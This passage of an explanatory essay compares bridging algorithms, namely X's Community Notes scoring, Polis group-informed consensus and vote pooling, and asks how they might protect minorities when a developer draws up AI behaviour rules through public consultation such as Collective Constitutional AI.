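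There is more evidence on whether vote pooling elects moderates than on its other effects, but even this evidence comes from few cases, and the causes are hard to separate. The 15 mayoral contests took place in only five towns, often with the same parties and sometimes the same candidates. Fiji adopted the alternative vote after its leaders had begun to compromise, so moderation helped to cause the reform as well as resulting from it. Alaska had weak parties and many independent voters before it changed its system. Reilly and colleagues argue that if the reform failed there, it would be unlikely to work elsewhere. By the same reasoning, its success there is weak evidence that it would work where voters are firmly attached to their groups.

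This evidence has a further gap for an AI developer. Voters in a consultation on behaviour rules choose the policies themselves, and there may be no candidates to make more moderate or minority members to elect. Group C needs to know whether it will get Rule 1 or Rule 3, and studies of vote pooling have measured that kind of outcome least.

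## How Community Notes finds notes that opposing raters accept

In Community Notes, the programme on the social network X (formerly Twitter) that began as Birdwatch, people judge texts instead of candidates. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm selects which ones X displays under the posts. A note can stay hidden even with far more supporters than opponents if nearly all the supporters come from one side.

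X's software infers the volunteers' viewpoints from their past ratings instead of asking about their politics. This means nobody has to decide in advance which groups count, unlike in Bosnia, where the drafters of the constitution did.

Twitter at first simply required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Researchers warned that a coordinated group could abuse this rule. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) described the algorithm that replaced it in *Birdwatch*. They all worked at Twitter, but X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders have also been able to test the algorithm.

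### From ratings to a score

The algorithm starts from a table, or matrix, with a row for each rater and a column for each note. A cell contains 1 if the rater found the note helpful, 0 if not, and nothing if that person never rated it. X later added 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". Most cells are empty. In the first 45 weeks, the average note had only about 10 ratings, so Wojcik and colleagues left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

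The algorithm then searches for the numbers that best predict the ratings people actually gave, using this formula:

*predicted rating = global mean + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The global mean is a baseline for every rating. Leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. Viewpoints are positions on a single scale that runs from negative to positive. When a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating, and when they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoints, and it is the note's score.

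The table below applies the formula to two notes. The global mean and the leniency come from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used them to imitate real ratings. The other numbers are made up.

| | Note with broad support | Note with one-sided support |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rater's leniency | 0.25 | 0.25 |
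| Note's intercept | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Prediction for a rater at +0.5 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Prediction for a rater at −0.5 | 0.74 | 0.12 |

Raters at +0.5 like the two notes almost equally, so the difference between the notes shows up only in ratings from the other side.

With so few ratings per note, many different sets of numbers would fit the data about equally well. The algorithm chooses among them by adding a penalty for numbers far from zero, a technique called regularisation. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept, including the global mean and the raters' leniency, but only 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Explaining a rating by an intercept therefore adds five times as much penalty as explaining it by a viewpoint of the same size.

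Suppose everyone who rated a note has a viewpoint of +1 and likes it more than most notes. A high intercept would explain this, and so would a note viewpoint that matches theirs. The combination with the smallest penalty attributes five sixths of the extra approval to viewpoint and one sixth to the intercept. But if raters at +1 and −1 both like the note, viewpoint can't explain it, because any note viewpoint that raises the predicted rating for one side lowers it equally for the other. The algorithm then has to raise the intercept. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they would rather miss some good notes than publish bad ones.

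### The threshold for publication

In 2022 Twitter displayed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40 and labelled it "not helpful" if its intercept was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings. According to Truong and colleagues, who worked from X's June 2025 code, the basic rule for displaying a note now requires an intercept above 0.4 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5. The viewpoint limit excludes strongly partisan notes even if their intercepts are high. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, also give 0.4 as the threshold for publication, but put the "not helpful" cutoff at −0.05.

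The algorithm runs twice. After the first run, it gives each note a provisional label and removes any rater whose early ratings matched fewer than about two thirds of those labels. It also removes people who have written too many unhelpful notes. In the original data, these filters removed roughly half of raters and half of ratings before the second run.

X has since added further checks. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a revision of the official Community Notes documentation, describes separate models for particular topics and for countries where the programme is new. If more raters call a note incorrect than their viewpoints and past behaviour would predict, the note must meet a higher threshold or cannot appear at all. Another rule labels a note "not helpful" when raters on both sides of zero on the viewpoint scale mostly reject it. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of notes up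 to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank, describes a check that holds back notes whose early support comes mainly from one side, even when most ratings are positive.

### A large camp and a small camp

A simplified example without regularisation shows how far this departs from a majority vote. Suppose 80% of raters are in a camp at +1, 20% are in a camp at −1, and all are equally lenient. A note's score is then the approval the formula predicts from a rater at zero, halfway between the camps.

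| | Large camp (80%) | Small camp (20%) | Average of all ratings | Score at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note 1 has more supporters, but Note 2 wins because each camp contributes half of the score, whatever its size. This gives the writer of Note 1 a good reason to revise it. Persuading another tenth of the small camp, only 2% of all raters, would raise the score by five points. The same gain from the large camp would require persuading another 8% of all raters.

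The result depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. Adding the same amount to every rater's viewpoint and adjusting the notes' intercepts to match would leave all the predictions unchanged, so without regularisation zero could be anywhere. If it were at the average rater's viewpoint, which is +0.6 here, Note 1 would score 74% and win, as it would in an ordinary count. In the real system, the regularisation penalties determine where zero lies, and they may not put it exactly halfway between the camps. The small camp is therefore probably protected less neatly than the example suggests.

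### A minority on both sides of the divide

The algorithm does much less for a cross-cutting minority, whose members are spread across both sides of the main political divide. Suppose 10% of the raters in each camp belong to a small religion. None of them finds a certain note helpful, perhaps because it misdescribes their faith, but 80% of the other raters do.

Approval is then 72% in both camps, so the note scores 72%, the same as its simple average, and would beat Note 2. The minority's unanimous objection lowers the score by only eight points, so its members have no more influence than their headcount gives them.

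If the same 10% had formed one of the two camps, with everyone else in the other, the note would have scored 40%, halfway between 80% and zero. The same number of people object, equally strongly, in both cases. The score differs only because the objection now follows the divide that the software has detected.

The filter on raters could make things worse for this minority. If its members often disagreed with the published outcomes, the algorithm might remove their ratings altogether, and the score would return to 80%.

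One solution could be to place each rater on several scales instead of one. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second scale, but it reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept one and expected to add others as the programme grew. Truong and colleagues and Alimohammadi and colleagues describe a model that still has only one. Even a second scale might not help a small religion, because the algorithm would use it for whichever disagreement explained the most ratings. If the religion's members were a tenth of the raters and each objected to a few notes, their disagreement would explain very few ratings.

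The single scale captures the main divide well. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared it with users' political positions in 13 countries, estimated from which members of parliament they follow. The researchers used the position of a post's author to predict whether notes on the post would fall above or below zero on the scale. Accuracy, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the scale also partly reflected attitudes toward elites.

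This is good evidence that the algorithm balances the two main political camps, including in countries Twitter did not design it for. It is much weaker evidence about how the algorithm treats minorities that belong to neither camp. Truong and colleagues point out that bias can also follow race, gender, age or social class, which the model represents only when they coincide with the main scale. X's topic models might help in some cases, since the main disagreement within one topic can differ from the main disagreement overall. But each topic has far fewer ratings, and a minority may still be too small to shape the scale.

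### The effects of published notes

Before Twitter introduced the algorithm to the public, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed users who were not part of the programme. Some saw only a potentially misleading post, and others saw it with a note. In April 2022, those who saw a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

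In an earlier survey comparing ranking methods, notes chosen by the new algorithm reduced agreement with misleading posts by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that passed the old 84% rule. Twitter used this survey to choose its algorithm, so the 41% figure probably overstates the effect. People also found the new algorithm's notes more helpful, by about ten percentage points among Republicans and three among Democrats. But in the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

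Notes also affect how far a post spreads. In Twitter's own experiment, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tested this independently on 40,074 posts from 2023. They estimated how each post with a public note would have performed without one, using posts with a similar history whose proposed notes never appeared. After a note appeared, a post gained 45.7% fewer reposts, 43.5% fewer likes and 14.0% fewer views than estimated.

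But over a post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.4%, 13.0% and 5.7%, because most of the activity came before the note. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in early 2025 half of the successful notes took more than 15 hours after the post to be accepted. Some of this delay is inherent in the method, because a note needs ratings from both sides.

A note that both sides accept can still make people angrier. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the programme's first four years, cites a finding that displaying a note increased anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. The increases were greater for political posts.

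### Notes on contested subjects

Most notes never appear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined all 1.9 million notes that volunteers had proposed by March 2025, along with their 135 million ratings. Of the notes alleging that a post was misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and the remaining 85.22% stayed undecided. X displayed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, but it displayed notes about elections less often than other notes from the same weeks.

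| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

X also rarely displayed notes on posts from politically divisive accounts. Among posts with at least one proposed note, X displayed a note on 3% or fewer of Elon Musk's posts and on less than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's campaign account.

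These figures do not prove that the algorithm hides accurate notes about politics. Election notes may be worse on average, since partisans have more reason to write bad ones. Many undecided notes also received too few ratings for any method to assess them.

The absence of notes is harder to justify in a case from Los Angeles. After the mayoral primary in June 2026, people on X claimed that one update to the count had added 24,000 votes, none of them for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. In fact, a news agency's automated feed had loaded the other candidates' totals about a minute before his. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Of these notes, 51 correctly said the claim was false and many had plenty of ratings, but none appeared. A federal prosecutor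 from the Trump administration had also called the claim false, so the evidence did not come only from Pratt's opponents.

DiResta concluded that disagreement along party lines can effectively veto a basic fact-check. One rumour cannot show how often this happens, but there are signs it was not unique. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, examined false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no note on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

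The same problem can arise when the items are not fact-checks. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied the effects of bridging on 70 million links that people had shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging raised the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could push down links about controversial topics, because people who usually disagree are more likely to value the same recipe than the same article about abortion.

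A developer that ranked all proposed behaviour rules on a single list could get a similar result. Rules about politeness and clear writing would probably fill the top of the list, while rules about religion and politics, where people most need an agreed default, might be left out.

### Whether silence is a fault

Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, warned in 2022 that it needs at least a few people on each side who can agree, and that in an extreme case it might work well only on trivial topics. They added that in practice it had also produced good notes on contentious ones.

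Defenders of Community Notes can reply that it is meant to stay silent on disputed matters. In one survey, around 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side, so an official correction may persuade few of the people who most need it. If notes appear only when both sides accept them, readers have more reason to trust the notes they see. Publishing a partisan note by mistake could damage trust in all the others.

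Meta ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and gave Facebook, Instagram and Threads a system based on X's algorithm. Meta's September 2026 description of the system, *Community Notes*, states that publication "does not rely on majority rule" and that no note appears without enough agreement. Meta is also testing the system in 16 Latin American countries. TikTok has adopted the same core algorithm for its Footnotes programme. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that Meta's notes reached politicians in the 2026 midterms, but that some did not check facts.

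The defence is weakest when a claim is plainly false, as in Los Angeles. Showing no note then helps whoever made the claim, and any rater willing to reject an accurate note can help keep it from being shown. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also stress that X chooses how readily notes are withheld. X could publish more notes on divisive subjects by lowering its threshold or changing the penalties, but more one-sided notes would also be published.

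DiResta objects that Community Notes tests whether opponents can agree on a note, not whether the note is true. This objection is somewhat weaker for behaviour rules. Factual records can't settle whether a model should joke about a religion, so agreement between opponents is a more reasonable test for a rule than for a fact. But a failure to agree is a bigger problem for rules, because a model must still answer its users when it has no rule to follow.

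### Raters who suppress notes, and raters who conform

Researchers can't measure how many good notes the algorithm misses without knowing which notes are good, so Truong and colleagues simulated the ratings. In the simulation, they gave each note a true level of helpfulness and each rater a viewpoint, following the algorithm's own assumptions. They then ran X's code on the simulated ratings.

When all 2,000 simulated raters rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm missed only about 1% of the helpful ones. The next simulations used 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with the same uneven pattern of ratings as on X. The algorithm then typically left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished, even though every rater was honest. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the notes it published fell short of the standard for helpfulness.

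Dishonest raters did more damage. Truong and colleagues added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side. When these made up about 20% of all raters, the algorithm published almost none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes from the other side were unaffected. Where raters were polarised or chose notes according to their side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. The filter on raters didn't stop them because it compares each rater's ratings with the outcome, and there were enough dishonest raters to change the outcome.

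The simulated saboteurs could recognise a helpful note and never wavered, which real partisans are unlikely to match. But 5% of X's raters is more than 50,000 people, while 5% of a consultation with 1,000 participants is only 50. If the percentages carried over, a small campaign could keep a popular rule from passing. The best-organised group would hold this blocking power, and it might not be a vulnerable minority.

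Honest raters may also change their behaviour to suit the system. In September 2022 Twitter introduced a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it does not. New volunteers need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side of the scale then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that those who remained moved closer to the centre. They also found that the share of controversial notes among minority raters' ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

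Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest that people were voting for the outcome they expected instead of saying what they thought. This would be a serious problem for a bridging algorithm, which can only account for disagreement that people reveal. But other changes at about the same time could also explain the shift. Musk bought Twitter that October, many new volunteers joined, and the standard for a helpful note became looser. The researchers checked whether newcomers explained the shift and found that raters who had joined before the new score was introduced shifted more than those who joined afterwards. This supports their explanation but does not rule out the others.

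### Proposed repairs

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose running the formula once, measuring how far each person's ratings fall from its predictions, and then running it again with more weight on people whose ratings are easier to predict. Raters would no longer be judged by whether they agree with the outcome, so someone who consistently takes the minority side of the scale would keep her influence. On data from X, this method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

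Better predictions don't necessarily mean better notes, and this repair might harm a cross-cutting minority. In the earlier example, members of the small religion rate most notes much as their political camp does, but reject a few. The formula can't predict those rejections from a single viewpoint, so it would treat these raters as erratic and probably give them less weight.

Milli and colleagues suggest applying bridging separately to each topic, so that items on controversial topics are not ranked against items on easy ones. For AI rules, this would mean finding the most widely acceptable rule on each topic, such as religious jokes or moral advice. Every topic would then have a leading candidate, but that candidate might not have much support from either side.

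Truong and colleagues propose encouraging volunteers to rate notes from both sides and watching for a sudden drop in one side's published notes, which could indicate sabotage. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti would keep professional fact-checkers for subjects on which raters deadlock. Notes that cite professional fact-checks are already published more often, at a rate of 21.3% in the United States.

Another approach is to write better notes. X has let AI systems propose notes since 2025, although people still rate them. R Street Institute counted 31,464 notes by AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. Of these, 18.0% qualified for display, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. On political subjects, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the AI accounts could write only about posts they considered misleading, while about 18% of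 human notes argued that a post was not misleading. But raters praised the AI notes for their sources and neutral tone, which suggests that careful wording can win some support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

AI systems could also write better drafts of behaviour rules, but this would give whoever runs them considerable influence. DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X itself owns the six AI accounts that dominate note-writing on its platform.

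## How Polis scores agreement across opinion groups

Polis sorts participants into a few opinion groups, whereas Community Notes places each rater on a continuous scale. A statement scores well on Polis only if every group tends to agree with it.

Once the groups are known, anyone can work out a Polis score by hand. Finding the groups is harder, and the scores depend heavily on which groups are found.

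### From votes to opinion groups

The organiser of a Polis consultation writes a question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can write new ones for others to vote on.

According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software records these votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most people see only some of the statements, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

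The software then uses principal component analysis to turn the table into a two-dimensional map. With 100 statements, each person's votes form a point in a space of 100 dimensions. The analysis finds the direction in which these points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread. These two directions become the axes of the map, so people who vote alike usually appear close together.

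Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who have voted little toward the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis divides the total number of statements by the number a person voted on, then multiplies that person's distance from the centre by the square root of the result. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction.

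Another standard technique, k-means clustering, divides the map into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the others.

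### From groups to a score

For each group, Polis estimates how likely a member is to agree with a statement:

*estimated agreement = (members who agree + 1) / (members who voted + 2)*

The score, called group-informed consensus or group-aware consensus, is the product of these estimates across all the groups.

The added 1 and 2 keep very small samples from producing extreme results. If three members of a group have voted and all agreed, the estimate is 80% instead of 100%. If nobody in the group has voted, it is 50%. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does.

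Even one small group united against a statement can prevent it from scoring highly, according to *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis. A statement with 70% to 80% support in every group is more likely to score well than one that only the large groups like. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes Polis as following a "bridging hypothesis" when it picks winning statements this way. The formula therefore reflects a view about which statements should win.

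### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known use of Polis is a 2015 consultation on whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. It was part of vTaiwan, a public regulation-drafting process that civic technologists had helped set up. Small and colleagues report that close to 2,000 people took part and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements and the software dropped people who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

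The software found two groups, one for Uber and one against it. Both wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Agreement depended heavily on wording. People in the anti-Uber group tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Participants could therefore look for a version of a complaint that the other side would accept, instead of only choosing among fixed positions. Taiwan later adopted new rules for ride-sharing.

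This is encouraging evidence that Polis can find common ground between two organised interests. It is weaker evidence about small minorities, because the organisers had specifically invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers. The map's first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and its second 6.2%, so a disagreement that appeared mainly in the other 72% would have had little effect on the groups.

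### Scoring the four proposed rules

Suppose Polis analyses the invented consultation and finds three groups that match A, B and C. The table shows each rule's score in that case and its score if Polis puts B and C in one group. The scores leave out the added 1 and 2, which would change them by less than 0.005.

| Proposed rule | Approval overall | Score with A, B and C separate | Score with B and C merged |
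|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: jokes about any religion | 72.1% | 0.032 | 0.444 |
| Rule 2: neutral description | 65.0% | 0.275 | 0.423 |
| Rule 3: no depiction of C's sacred figures | 49.2% | 0.171 | 0.244 |
| Rule 4: A's moral view first | 60.5% | 0.029 | 0.158 |

With three groups, Rule 1 scores 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.05, or about 0.032. Rule 2 ranks first by a wide margin. Rule 3, which protects C, ranks second, well ahead of Rule 1, even though 229 fewer people approve of it. That is a considerable improvement for C, because Rule 3 failed under both majority approval and the group veto.

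The sponsors of Rule 1 also have a strong reason to seek support in C. Only seven members of C approve the rule, so seven more approvals there would double its score. Winning over all 56 members of A who don't approve it would raise the score by only a ninth.

Merging B and C undoes this. In the merged group, 217 of 440 members (49%) approve Rule 1. The 5% rate in C no longer appears in the calculation, so Rule 1 takes the lead even though nobody has changed a vote.

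C can also lose protection if too few of its members vote on a rule. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in the Taiwanese consultation voted on an average of only 10.57 of the 197 statements submitted. If no member of C had voted on Rule 1, Polis would put C's agreement at 50%. The rule would then score about 0.31 and beat Rule 2, even with the groups kept separate.

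Polis also weights its random choice of which statements to show people, favoring newer statements, ones that help place people on the map, and ones that have already won agreement. Gelauff (2026) calculates in *It Takes Three to Converse* that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one everyone rejected, if they are otherwise equal. If the first ten people to see Rule 3 happened to be members of A who dislike it, the rule might take a long time to reach many members of C. A software bug removed this weighting between March 2025 and July 2026, so the weighting did not affect every recent consultation.

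### What decides the number of groups

Polis usually finds two groups. Gelauff collected 119 consultations with at least 100 participants each and recalculated the number of groups from the final votes where possible.

| Number of groups | Consultations, as Polis reported | Consultations, as recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

Polis's number of opinion groups matched the recalculated number in only 70 of the 112 consultations where Gelauff could compare them. The two can differ because Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous one. A new number of groups must also come out best several times in a row before Polis adopts it. The outcome can therefore depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff does not argue that the recalculated numbers are better, but where the two differed, the recalculation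 usually produced more groups. A minority that Polis merged with a larger group might therefore have had its own group under a different procedure.

Polis's developers chose the limits of two and five groups. The software would split even a public that agreed on nearly everything into two groups, and it could never produce a sixth. For C, having too few groups is the greater danger. If the software forms only two, a religion with 14% of the participants will probably share a group with other people.

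The organiser also influences the groups, mainly by choosing statements. If most statements concern taxes and policing, and C votes like B on those subjects, the map will place them together however much they disagree about jokes. More statements about religion would make C easier to detect. In Gelauff's collection, the median organiser wrote 23 opening statements, and moderators rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. A few large consultations account for much of that figure, and the median consultation's rejection rate was considerably lower. An organiser who rejects statements as off-topic may also remove the ones that would have distinguished a minority.

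Splitting a group can also change the scores, as merging groups can. If the software divided A into three groups with identical opinions, A's approval rate would enter the product three times. Rule 3, which protects C, would then score 0.027 against 0.026 for Rule 1, losing nearly all of its lead.

The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges the problem on its page *Opinion Groups*, which says there is no one "right way" to detect groups. It describes k-means as an old and simple method that can find only limited kinds of patterns but is predictable and easy to interpret. Another page, *Opinion Group*, notes that groups need not come from an algorithm. An organiser could define them by people's answers to a few selected statements. A developer could use this to make sure C had its own group, but would then have to decide which other minorities deserved one, as anyone designing a group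 veto must.

### Why a cut-off works like a veto

The scores rank the rules, but the developer still has to decide how many to adopt. If it keeps the groups separate and adopts the top three, it gets Rules 2, 3 and 1. Rule 1 is included despite 5% approval in group C because only Rule 4 scores worse.

A minimum score gives C much firmer protection. The score is a product of approval rates between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed the smallest rate. If the developer requires a score of at least *T*, any rule with an approval rate below *T* in even one group fails, however popular it is elsewhere.

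*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a cut-off of 0.723 for Anthropic's Polis survey, which had two opinion groups. No statement with an estimated agreement below 72.3% in either group could qualify. About 28% of either group could therefore have blocked a statement by not agreeing with it, whereas a Bosnian-style veto lets half of a group's delegates stop a proposal by withholding their votes.

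A statement can reach *T* in every group and still fail. With a cut-off of 0.723, a statement with 80% agreement in each of two groups fails because it scores only 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If all *G* groups agree at the same rate, that rate must be at least the *G*th root of *T* for the statement to pass. At the same cut-off, this means about 85% with two groups, 90% with three and 94% with five.

A developer that used one fixed cut-off for every consultation would therefore be applying a stricter standard when the software found more groups. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports five groups in a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation. A statement that 70% of every group accepted would have scored about 0.17 there, but 0.49 in a consultation with two groups.

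With a cut-off of 0.15 in the invented consultation, the outcome for C depends on the clustering. If B and C are separate groups, the developer adopts Rules 2 and 3, the best possible result for C. If they are merged, it adopts all four rules, including the two that C most wanted to stop.

One could also object to the first result from the other side, because Rule 3 would pass against the wishes of most of A and most of B, as it would under a spread requirement without an overall majority.

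### A scale from majority to veto

Taking the *G*th root of a Polis score gives the geometric mean of the groups' approval rates. This turns the score back into something like a percentage and makes Polis easier to compare with other ways of averaging the groups. The order of the statements within a consultation stays the same.

All of these averages come from one formula, known as the power mean:

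*average = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Gᵖ) / G]^(1/p)*

Here the *x*'s are the approval rates of the *G* groups, and *p* sets how heavily the average weights the least satisfied group. When *p* is 1, the average is the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls toward 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls toward negative infinity, it approaches the lowest rate in any group.

| Proposed rule | All participants equal | Arithmetic mean of groups | Geometric mean (Polis's order) | Lowest group |
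|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 72.1% | 55.0% | 31.6% | 5% |
| Rule 2 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65% |
| Rule 3 | 49.2% | 60.0% | 55.5% | 40% |
| Rule 4 | 60.5% | 43.3% | 30.5% | 15% |

Requiring more than 50% in the last column is the same as the simplest group veto, so only Rule 2 passes.

The ranking changes most between the first two columns, before any multiplication. Counting the three groups equally puts Rules 2 and 3 ahead of Rule 1, because group C then has a third of the weight instead of 14%. The arithmetic and geometric means produce the same order in this example.

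Multiplying approval rates matters when one group dislikes a rule that the others love. Suppose a fifth rule had 95% approval in A and B but 10% in C. Its arithmetic mean would be 66.7%, enough to beat Rule 2, but its geometric mean would be only 45%. With an arithmetic mean, high approval in two groups can offset near-total rejection in a third. A geometric mean allows much less of this, and the lowest-group standard allows none.

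Bridging and vetoes are therefore more alike than their advocates sometimes suggest. They differ in how much support from other groups can make up for one group's opposition, and in who defines the groups. A constitution names the holders of a veto in advance, so they know they have it and can bargain with it. Under Polis, C's members can hold down a rule's score only if the software happens to put them in a group where their objection is visible.

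### Choosing a list that represents people

A consultation usually has to produce a list of statements, and choosing each one for its broad appeal can leave some people with nothing they like. Halpern and colleagues point out that if 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, a list of the most popular statements will include only statements from the first set. Polis also lists the statements that best distinguish each group, which helps, but they note that this does not rigorously guarantee fair representation.

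Halpern and colleagues propose a standard from the theory of elections called justified representation. If *n* people choose a list of *k* statements, any *n/k* of them who all agree with some statement are numerous enough to deserve representation, so at least one of them must agree with something on the list. This is difficult to guarantee when people vote on only a few statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that fixes in advance which statements people see needs an impractical number of voters. Their method uses earlier votes to decide what later participants see.

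Justified representation is a weak requirement, and a list of rules could meet it for C without including Rule 3, the rule that protects C. In a list of eight rules, 125 of the 1,000 participants would be enough to claim a place, and 133 members of C approve Rule 3. But including Rule 2 would already satisfy any such claim from within C, because only 49 of its members do not approve that rule.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a list of participants' opinions. It uses six consultations about protest, each with 105 to 307 American participants. Each participant had written an opinion and voted on some of the others, and software had estimated the missing votes. One measure was the share of participants who agreed with none of the chosen opinions.

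The study's bridging method ranked each opinion by its lowest approval rate among five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative. Ranking by the lowest rate works much like a group veto, whereas Polis multiplies the groups' rates together. The method needed no clustering because participants chose their own groups. The alternatives included choosing the most popular opinions, choosing opinions as different from each other as possible, and three methods based on justified representation. Two of these three also tried to match each chosen opinion with an equal share of the participants, so that one very popular opinion could not satisfy justified representation almost alone.

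On the two most controversial questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented people no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse. Bridging consistently beat popularity, but it usually left more people unrepresented than the methods designed for proportional representation. The researchers' own method, which combined balanced representation with a preference for varied opinions, typically did best for lists of two or three opinions. With somewhat longer lists, choosing for variety alone could beat the other two representation methods. Bridging was best at finding an opinion that every political group could accept, as its design suggests.

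The comparison covered only two controversial questions, and nobody used these lists in a live consultation. Hafid and colleagues repeated it on British data, but had to leave out bridging because the data lacked political labels. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which participants felt better represented by a summary chosen by a method from voting theory than by a Polis summary.

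These results count against relying on bridging alone to summarise what a divided public thinks. They matter less for choosing behaviour rules, because a list can represent everyone and still contain rules that conflict. A report on public opinion can include both Rule 1 and Rule 3, but a model asked for a joke depicting one of C's sacred figures can't follow both, so the developer would still need a way to decide between them.

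## How public agreement has been used to write rules for AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model. They used Polis to score the conflicting proposals and trained a model on the highest-scoring ones. This project, Collective Constitutional AI, was the first direct use of bridging to write rules for an AI model. OpenAI has since consulted the public too, but its methods give no special weight to agreement across groups.

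### Collective Constitutional AI

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The sample did not account for race because the company's demographic data did not include it. Huang and colleagues accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends, since trials without this filter had produced many useless statements. They chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. As a result, nobody can check whether, for example, most Black participants rejected a rule that passed.

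The organisers supplied 21 opening statements, and participants could add their own after voting on 30 statements. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and requests that a written rule could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

Polis found two opinion groups, with published sizes of 708 and 386, which total 92 more than the 1,002 people in the sample. In the 2023 post that announced the project, Huang and colleagues explain that the figure showing the groups uses raw data from before they removed invalid participants, which probably accounts for the difference. The published average of 34 votes per person fits this explanation, because 38,252 votes from 1,002 people would average about 38.

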